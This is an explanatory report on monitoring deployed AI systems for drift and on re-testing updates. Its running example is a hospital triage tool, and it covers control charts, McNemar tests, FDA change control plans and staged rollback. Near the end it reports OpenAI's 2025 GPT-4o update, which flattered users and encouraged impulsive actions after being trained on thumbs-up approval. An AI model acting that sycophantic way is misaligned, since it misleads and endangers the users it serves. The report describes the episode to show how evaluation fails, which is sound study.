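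| Outcome rate | The share of arrivals who are urgent falls from 5% to 2.5% | Sensitivity may stay the same, but only about one flag in nine is right instead of one in five |
| Relation between them | A new treatment helps stroke patients up to 24 hours after the first symptoms, so "weak arm since last night" becomes urgent | The tool misses these patients, although their records look the same as before |

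Real events often combine all three. COVID-19 brought hospitals a new kind of patient, kept many others at home and made a cough a more worrying symptom.

A hospital can see changes in the inputs on the day they happen. It notices a change in the outcome rate only when it learns how urgent the patients were. It has to compare inputs and outcomes for the same patients to notice a change in the relation between them.

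### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest way to find input drift is to compare recent arrivals with those in the original test. One common distance measure, the population stability index (PSI), divides a variable into bands and compares the share of patients in each:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If the share of patients who arrive by ambulance rises from 20% to 30%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) − 0.10 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about 0.05. Analysts often treat values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as large, but these limits are conventions with no particular connection to patients' safety.

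Small batches make the PSI unreliable. In simulations of 30-day monitoring periods, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 cases per batch. With ten age bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for 50 patients and about 0.045 for 200.

A two-sample test accounts for the size of the batch and gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes building all monitoring from such tests. For X-rays or free text, a program first turns each item into a list of numbers, and the test compares the lists.

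A hospital that tests 20 inputs every week at the 5% level can expect about one false alarm a week, and staff may soon start to ignore the alarms. It can divide the 5% among the 20 tests, but in the simulations this correction often made real drift harder to detect.

### Does input drift mean worse performance?

A change in a system's inputs sometimes signals a change in its performance, but the evidence is mixed, so an input alarm should prompt a check of performance rather than replace one. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. A two-sample test detected the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, but the AUROC of a model that looked for 14 findings on the X-rays hardly changed.

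The stable AUROC is only partly reassuring. It was an average over the 14 findings, and a program had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect such automatic labels, which would hide a real decline in performance.

Their test was also much more sensitive to some changes than to others. When they artificially added patients aged 18 to 35, it detected an increase of 5%, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. With samples of 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of men. With 4,000 images, which a small hospital might need months to collect, it detected the increase only when it reached 40%.

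*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where input drift did coincide with harm. The study's model predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests. The monitoring detected both changes, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. However, when two other hospitals replaced a heart test with a more sensitive version, the monitoring detected no drift.

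Several of these shifts hurt particular groups of patients more than the average, so a hospital that gets an input alarm should check the results for each important group.

A model's performance can also decline without any obvious warning in the data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They trained the models on one year of data and measured their errors on later data, repeating this 20,000 times with different dates. Performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations, although the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

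On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot fully explain such failures and should not be the only trigger for checks.

The 91% figure comes from models that predicted quantities such as tomorrow's temperature. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, points out that it is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. A triage tool may degrade faster or more slowly than those models.

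Two studies from late 2026 illustrate how much depends on the application. In fraud detection, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that every model got worse over four successive periods as the inputs drifted. It also reports no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud, so input drift seems to have been enough to cause the decline.

By contrast, *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) found that input alarms were almost useless for models that process radio signals. They went off in 38% of the periods when performance was much worse and in 31% of the other periods. A monitor of the model's estimation error raised alarms in 82% of the periods when performance was much worse and in 9% of the others.

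### Missing and late data

Simple faults in the flow of data may be a better warning than changes in the patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months while their models and cut-offs stayed the same. These are the results for a system that predicts which patients will soon need intensive care:

| | Before launch | First six months | Later |
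|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The AUROC barely changed in the first six months, but by then the calibration slope had fallen well below its ideal value of 1, so the highest risk estimates were too high. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and late data in three. Changes in patients' age and other demographic characteristics had little association with calibration.

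The study covers one organisation and shows associations rather than causes. It still gives the triage provider an inexpensive place to start, because software can count missing ages and delayed records every day without medical labels.

### A falling outcome rate

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which of its more than five million primary care patients are likely to die or be admitted to hospital within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithm's results for 2016 and 2020. The share of patients who had one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among patients the algorithm ranked in the top tenth for risk, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

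The algorithm produced about 18,000 more false positives, but accuracy and AUROC held steady, so a hospital that tracked only those two measures would have missed the increase.

The lower outcome rate explains nearly all of the decline. The algorithm always places a tenth of patients in the high-risk group, and it caught about 48% of the true cases in both years. If it had caught exactly 48.4% in both years, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 14.4%. The health service could therefore have considered flagging fewer people, since retraining the model to rank patients better was not the obvious remedy.

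### Estimates before the outcomes are known

Testers can estimate performance in several ways while they wait for outcomes. One way is to reweight the old results for each group to match the new mix of patients, as in the earlier example of a hospital with more infants.

Testers can also use the tool's own probabilities to estimate the share of urgent patients it catches. If one week's probabilities add up to 46 for the flagged patients and 4 for the unflagged patients, the tool has probably caught about 46 of 50 urgent patients, or 92%. This works only if the probabilities are still well calibrated, and Kopanitsa's results suggest that calibration can be among the first things to get worse.

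According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. They would miss the effect of the new stroke treatment because they would still classify arm weakness from the night before as non-urgent.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor based on how much different models disagree about new cases. It is designed to ignore harmless drift and raise an alarm only when performance is likely to suffer. This is promising for hospitals that wait a long time for outcomes, but agreement between models is weak evidence that they still perform well if they were all trained on the same outdated records.

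*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small set of real labels to correct an error estimate based on many labels predicted by a program. Suppose a program labels 1,000 arrivals, and the triage tool's error rate is 20% by those labels. Doctors then label 200 of the same arrivals. On these 200, the tool's error rate is 23% by the doctors' labels and 21% by the program's. The hospital adds the two-point difference to the original 20% and estimates the overall error rate at 22%.

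### How long does it take to notice a decline?

Suppose the triage tool's sensitivity falls from 93% to 88% at a hospital with 50 urgent arrivals a week. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. It can adapt the sample-size formula used for the original test:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.93 × 0.07) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.05]² ≈ 193 urgent patients

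The triage hospital needs almost four weeks to see 193 urgent patients, and it must then wait to find out which patients were urgent. In Kopanitsa's four systems, outcomes took between 24 hours and eight weeks to arrive. If the hospital's outcomes take two weeks, it will notice the problem after about six weeks. By then it will have seen 300 urgent patients, and the tool will have missed about 36 of them instead of 21.

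The same fall in sensitivity takes far longer to detect in a small group. If only two urgent patients a week speak little of the local language, detecting it among them would take almost two years.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each check. With 13 checks a year, the hospital has a 49% chance of at least one, even if the tool never gets worse. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes checks that need true outcomes as more suitable for periodic audits than for live monitoring.

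Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by checking the model against an outcome that is known sooner. For a model that predicts survival over 30 days, a hospital can check how well it predicts survival over five days. The triage hospital could use admission to intensive care within a day, which appears automatically in its records, and ask doctors to label a sample of cases only if the model seems to perform poorly on this measure.

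### Control charts

A hospital does not have to wait for a full batch of 193 patients. A control chart follows results as they come in and raises an alarm when they cross a limit. The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small pieces of evidence. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, on monitoring surgeons' results, gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. With an acceptable miss rate of 7% and an unacceptable one of 12%, the score for each urgent patient is:

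- ln(0.12/0.07) = +0.54 if the tool missed the patient
- ln(0.88/0.93) = −0.055 if the tool flagged the patient.

The total starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good results cannot hide a later decline. At 12 misses per 100 urgent patients, the total rises by about 1.6 for every 100. At seven misses, the scores add up to a negative number, so the total tends to stay near zero.

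With an alarm limit of 3, the chart would detect a fall in sensitivity to 88% after fewer than 200 urgent patients on average. If a software fault suddenly cut sensitivity to 70%, the chart would detect it after about 25 urgent patients, or half a week's worth. A hospital that checked patients in batches of 193 would let that fault continue for a month.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on simulated shifts in data for 16 diseases, with three runs for each. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the average delay before detection rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods, and the number of shifts detected fell from 41 to 38 out of 48.

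### When a successful flag looks like a mistake

Monitoring can mislead when people act on a prediction. Suppose the triage hospital counts a patient as urgent only if the patient later goes into intensive care. The tool flags 465 of 500 patients who would need intensive care without prompt treatment. Nurses see the flagged patients quickly, and early treatment keeps 200 of them out of intensive care. The hospital then counts only 300 urgent patients, of whom the tool flagged 265. The tool's measured sensitivity has fallen from 93% to 88%, the decline the hospital was watching for, because successful treatment removed 200 correctly flagged patients from the count.

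Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that the more effective a system is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. This could explain part of the worsening calibration in Kopanitsa's study. The two systems whose calibration slopes fell the most gave staff alerts or lists of patients, and successfully treating high-risk patients makes predictions of high risk look exaggerated.

The bias can also make a system look better than it is. For example, sepsis alerts may have prompted the blood cultures and antibiotics that researchers used to define sepsis.

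The cleanest solution is to hide the predictions for a random selection of patients, but few emergency departments would want to withhold a warning about a possible stroke. Researchers can instead adjust for treatment statistically. This works only if some patients with similar risks received different treatment, and such differences become rarer as staff follow the system more closely.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated both approaches for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Monitoring without any adjustment was the fastest way to detect a decline in performance that affected all patients, but one of the slowest in some other cases. The most powerful of the adjusted methods checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. Randomising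 treatment sped up detection only in some cases.

A simpler option for the triage hospital is to have doctors label how urgent each patient's case was on arrival, so that patients saved by early treatment still count as urgent.

### Incidents, complaints and new places

Some triggers for re-testing, such as a serious incident, can be noticed without statistics. AGORA's copy of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for the triage tool, which doesn't treat patients but can delay their care by putting them at the back of the queue.

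Under Article 73 of the original Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect an evaluation of the causes, so it needs to preserve the version that failed.

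One death does not prove that performance has declined, because at a sensitivity of 93% the tool misses three or four urgent patients in an ordinary week. The investigators need to find out whether the miss was one of these expected errors or has a cause that affects other patients. If new reception software cuts off complaints after 40 characters, a single case justifies a new test, because the fault can affect every patient with a longer complaint.

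Article 72 requires the provider to look for problems before they cause such incidents. The provider must have a plan for post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. Most of these data belong to the hospitals, so the provider's contract with them should specify what they will send and how often. According to the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European authorities stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

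Feng, Phillips and colleagues recommend hospital units that monitor AI systems, partly because a provider that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest. But one hospital has far fewer cases than the provider could pool from all its customers.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but they don't reliably show how common a fault is, because a patient who waited too long, for example, may not know that software influenced the queue. Staff reactions can mislead too. In Kopanitsa's two systems with data on how staff responded to alerts, those responses had no clear connection with calibration.

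Use at a new site or on a new group of patients should also prompt a new test, even when it falls within the intended purpose. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-screening system that passed a test on images from many hospitals but is then used mostly in clinics with poorer cameras. Its average performance in the original test no longer applies. An input monitor might miss this kind of change, because hospitals often don't record the characteristics that define the new group.

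### Waymo's freeway suspension

Incidents recently led to a pause for Waymo's driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. After similar incidents in May, the DMV had already restricted the cars and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) adds that the company had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June.

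Because the problem came back, the DMV called it "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its fix works. The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

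Waymo's crash statistics leave out freeways, so they could not have revealed this fault. Waymo says the November incidents also caused no collisions or injuries (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). A few near misses were enough to justify a pause because driving into a closed lane full of workers is clearly a failure, whatever the car's average record.

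The earlier corrective steps were not enough, so closing an incident report is not enough without testing the fix in a wide range of construction zones. Waymo's wider pause was also sensible, because a fault that appears on one freeway could also appear on others where no incident has happened yet. The company restricted only the use in doubt and continued city rides.

Pausing a system can be quicker than fixing it. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two further safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Under the AI Act, a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so a hospital might just see its triage tool stop working overnight.

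### Fixed dates or events?

Some rules require tests at fixed intervals. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law sets no pass mark. It also does not cover age, so an audit could miss the problem with the hiring model described earlier, which began to reject qualified older applicants more often. An employer could also change the tool a week after an audit and not have it audited again for almost a year.

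In 2011 guidance, American bank regulators advised banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. Each review was meant to check whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient. This is more flexible than a full annual re-test, because a bank can do less work on a stable model and more on one whose customers or markets have changed.

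Scheduled tests alone are slow to detect a drop in performance. If the triage tool's sensitivity falls from 93% to 88% at a random point between two yearly tests, the hospital will find out six months later on average. By then the tool will have missed about 65 more urgent patients than it would have at 93%, compared with about 15 more under the six-week monitoring described above.

Event triggers can be much faster and can save work. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model when they detected drift gave better results than updating it at fixed intervals. They also report that updating on drift raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. That figure is hard to believe, since the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The comparison with fixed intervals is more useful, but it comes from one simulation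 on past data.

However, an event trigger works only if somebody has chosen the right event to watch for. Vela and colleagues' models sometimes failed without any visible change in the data, and a new stroke treatment would not set off an alarm that monitors input data. A provider can also persuade itself that an awkward incident was too minor to require a new test, whereas a fixed date for re-testing is harder to dismiss.

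The triage provider therefore needs both. It could count missing and late inputs every day, keep a CUSUM chart of labelled cases, investigate each serious incident immediately and repeat the main accuracy test every year. A busy department with a changing population might need that test every six months. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop thresholds in advance. The hospital should also name someone who can switch the tool off at any hour if drift or a software fault occurs.

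## How is a re-test designed, and can it be agreed in advance?

When a change requires re-testing, the provider has to choose which tests to repeat. Repeating them all would be safest, but the trial with nurses could take months by itself, and a provider that had to wait that long for every update might put off fixing small faults.

### Deciding what to repeat

The provider traces what the change can affect, from the altered part of the software to the parts that use its output and the people who act on the result. It repeats the tests for everything along that path and records why the other results still hold. The EU's Blue Guide, as noted earlier, accepts this approach. For three changes to the triage tool, the choices might be:

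| Test in the original plan | Flag moves on the screen | Programmer corrects infants' ages | Provider retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, overall and by group | No | Infants only, if other scores stay identical | Yes |
| Reworded complaints | No | Infants only | Yes |
| Damaged records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Surge of patients | Short check | No | Only if the model runs more slowly |
| Nurses at work with the tool | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool now makes different mistakes |

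The provider can easily check whether the correction to infants' ages affects other patients by running the old and corrected versions on the same 10,000 records and comparing the scores. If only infants' scores differ, the earlier results for everyone else remain valid, and no doctor has to label a record. If thousands of adults' scores differ, the programmer has probably made a mistake.

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which functions use an altered line. Retraining a model leaves no such path, because what the model has learned is spread over thousands or billions of numbers, and retraining can adjust all of them at once. For example, adding records from rural hospitals could change the score the model gives a city child with a fever.

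Changes can also interact. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that medical device makers test the whole device after each change and again with all the changes combined, and compare it with the original and the latest version.

### New errors behind an unchanged score

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to find what used to work and no longer does. For an AI system, comparing overall scores is not enough. Suppose the old and new versions of the triage tool each miss 35 of the same 500 urgent patients, so both have a sensitivity of 93%:

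| | New version flags | New version misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version flags | 445 | 20 | 465 |
| Old version misses | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 465 | 35 | 500 |

Only 15 patients appear in both groups of 35. The update therefore misses 20 urgent patients whom the old version caught, and catches 20 others whom the old version missed.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a difference between two versions tested on the same cases. It ignores the cases on which they agree. With b for the patients only the old version caught and c for those only the new one caught, the formula is:

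χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the versions are equally good, the result exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here b and c are both 20, so the result is 0. In an earlier example, the new version caught 14 patients whom the old one had missed, but missed 4 whom the old one had caught, so the result is 5.6. With so few disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss, and 18 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 about 3% of the time.

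A result of 0 doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. With 20 disagreements each way among 500 patients, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from −2.5 to +2.5 percentage points. A provider that wants to show the update is no worse should decide beforehand the largest loss it would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The update passes if the loss at the lower end of the interval is smaller than the margin, so this one would pass with a margin of three points but not two.

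McNemar's test also compares only totals, so doctors should read the 20 newly missed cases. If 12 of those patients are over 80, but only 2 of the newly caught patients are, the update has probably shifted errors onto the oldest patients.

### Why new errors matter

Some new errors are almost unavoidable when a model is replaced. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Each was right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4%. The paper calls a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a "negative flip". Even replacing a model with a far better one produced negative flips on 3% of images.

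New errors can do more harm than old ones because people learn when to distrust a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which paid online workers decided whether box-like objects were defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice from an AI assistant and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also find the right answer themselves for no reward, so they made money only by learning when the assistant erred.

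Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better than they would have with the old assistant when the update only removed errors, but worse when it introduced new kinds of error, because they had to relearn when to trust the assistant.

The same effect is plausible among nurses, though a game about boxes cannot show how large it would be. A nurse who knows that the tool misses vague complaints will check those patients, and may not notice when it starts to miss clear ones.

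Bansal and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the second model was right in only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Few real updates involve such a large jump in data, and a neural network on the same task was still right in 76% of the cases it had got right before its update.

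Language models show the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge how relevant documents are to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model got right. Nearly all model families lost many more correct judgments under a different prompt, so a provider that changes its supplier's model should also re-test its own instructions.

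*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked in three families of tasks for signs that predict which answers an update will spoil, and found none that worked everywhere. Running both versions on the same cases therefore remains the safer method. The cases should include damaged or manipulated inputs because, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains, an update can also lose robustness on individual cases.

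Developers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Some researchers require the negative flip rate to be zero or below a fixed limit, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). A triage provider could put such a limit in its test plan, but a limit of zero would block almost every retrained model, including much better ones.

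### Keeping, extending or replacing the test set

Reusing the old test set gives the clearest comparison, because any difference in results comes from the software, not the patients. It suits small corrections, as long as developers have not gradually fitted the tool to those cases. If the tool gains a new input or a new group of patients, the provider needs to add cases that cover them.

Doctors eventually have to relabel or replace some test cases. For example, if a new treatment makes late-arriving stroke patients urgent, their old labels become wrong. Developers can keep the infant cases they studied while fixing the age error, but only for regression tests. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will replace older data so that results reflect current patients and standards of care.

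Scores from different test sets are not directly comparable. Suppose the old version scored 93% on the old set and 88% on a new one, while the new version scores 91% on the new set. The new cases are harder, and the update is three percentage points better on them. The provider should therefore keep old versions in working order and run the most recent one on every new test set.

A re-test on fresh data can compare two versions by labelling only the cases on which they disagree. Suppose both versions run on 10,000 new arrivals and disagree about 400. Doctors label those 400 and find 40 urgent patients, of whom the new version flagged 28 and the old one 12. The update therefore catches 16 more urgent patients. This method can't give the sensitivity of either version, because nobody has looked for urgent patients whom both missed.

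### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American regulators traditionally evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged. This approach suits AI poorly because a maker may want to retrain its model every year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes, and the tests for them, when it authorises the device. If the maker follows the plan, it can release those changes without another submission.

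The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected from it.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with acceptance thresholds for each change.
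- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Plans are optional, and the 2024 text recommends that they contain a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's intended use. One of its examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the maker cannot advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contained no test for it.

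Suppose the triage tool has gained a diagnostic function and its provider wants to sell it in the United States. Part of the plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain once a year on the previous year's arrivals, with the same inputs and intended purpose |
| Test data | 720 urgent patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, at least half of them from the past year |
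| Acceptance | Sensitivity no more than three points below that of the original version, and specificity still above 75% |
| Main risk | New records come mostly from large hospitals |
| Safeguard | Separate threshold for small hospitals |
| If the test fails | Keep the present version and record the failure |

If the two versions are equally sensitive and disagree on 8% of urgent patients, as in the earlier example, the update has about an 80% chance of passing the sensitivity comparison.

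Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers could not identify what was keeping makers from using them.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its first version used only the scans. The second also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity, and falls back on the first when these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, a team that includes the software's developers, ran both versions on the same 300 patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%.

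The versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published figures imply that the new version was right about eight of them and the old one about two. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. The paper reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, apparently because the test compared how many patients each version flagged (63 in both cases) rather than how often each was right.

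The update passed its non-inferiority test easily, since the interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points and the margin was ten points. That margin is wide, because a tool that detects 41% of cases would lose about a quarter of its correct detections if its sensitivity fell by ten points. The test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018 and had already been used to test the first version, so, as the researchers acknowledge, this was not a new independent validation. The study is good evidence that the update did little to worsen the tool's performance on those patients, but weak evidence of how it performs on current patients.

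### Changes foreseen under the AI Act

The AI Act's exemption for foreseen changes is much vaguer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes the FDA's plan as the most developed outside model for this exemption, but a European authority might not accept a plan written that way.

The bigger difference is who approves the plan. In the US, FDA staff review the plan before the device goes on sale. In Europe, a provider that assesses its own triage tool also approves its own plan. If a notified body assesses the system, as with many medical devices, it can at least object to a vague plan or a generous margin.

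### Does advance approval weaken review?

Under an American plan, the FDA approves a method before anyone knows the results, and the maker alone then judges whether each update passed. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes made under the plan, even if the maker later submits the device for another reason. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that a failed update may be tested again if the cause proves unrelated to the plan. A server crash is a fair reason for a second attempt, but a maker could also explain away a bad result by blaming an "unusual" sample of patients.

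Defenders reply that the permission is narrow. A plan does not allow unlimited autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Baumhardt adds that the FDA can seize a device if its maker departs from the plan without authorisation, and may refuse a plan from a maker with a poor quality record. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that separate reviews could delay improvements by years, which also harms patients.

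The reply is convincing for narrow changes with clear thresholds, but it doesn't remove the risk that nobody outside the company checks the test. Publishing the results of every re-test, including failures, would help. The FDA recommends that makers update a device's labelling with its current performance and the data behind each change, but that recommendation covers only updates that reach users.

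### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A re-test can also miss a fault because nobody measured it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

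OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with a model update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive figures over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

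More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured success by users' approval, and people may well give more approval to a model that flatters them. A triage provider would make a similar mistake if it judged an update by nurses' satisfaction, since nurses may prefer a tool that raises fewer alarms even if it misses more strokes.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures are good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. These measures address the fault it found. The testers' unease offers a more general lesson because it supports the earlier argument for unscripted testing.

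### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the provider gives an update to a few users first and extends it only if the results stay good. Suppose 40 hospitals use the triage tool and each sees 50 urgent patients a week. An update with an undetected fault cuts sensitivity from 93% to 70%, and outcomes take two weeks to arrive. If all 40 hospitals install the update at once, the tool will miss about 920 additional urgent patients in those two weeks, compared with about 46 if only two hospitals install it first.

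The first hospitals to receive an update should differ from one another. Those that volunteer may have new software and plenty of nurses, and an update that works there could still fail in a small department that records complaints differently. The provider should also decide beforehand how long each stage lasts and which results will stop the release.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. OpenAI finished releasing its update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could act quickly because the previous version was still available.

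Going back to the old version also has drawbacks. In the study of relevance judgments, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct answers, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer one's. A hospital that restores the old triage tool will again miss patients whom the update had started to catch, and its nurses will have to readjust. The old version may also contain a security flaw that the update fixed. The provider should therefore test the rollback before release and check that warnings still appear on the nurse's screen.
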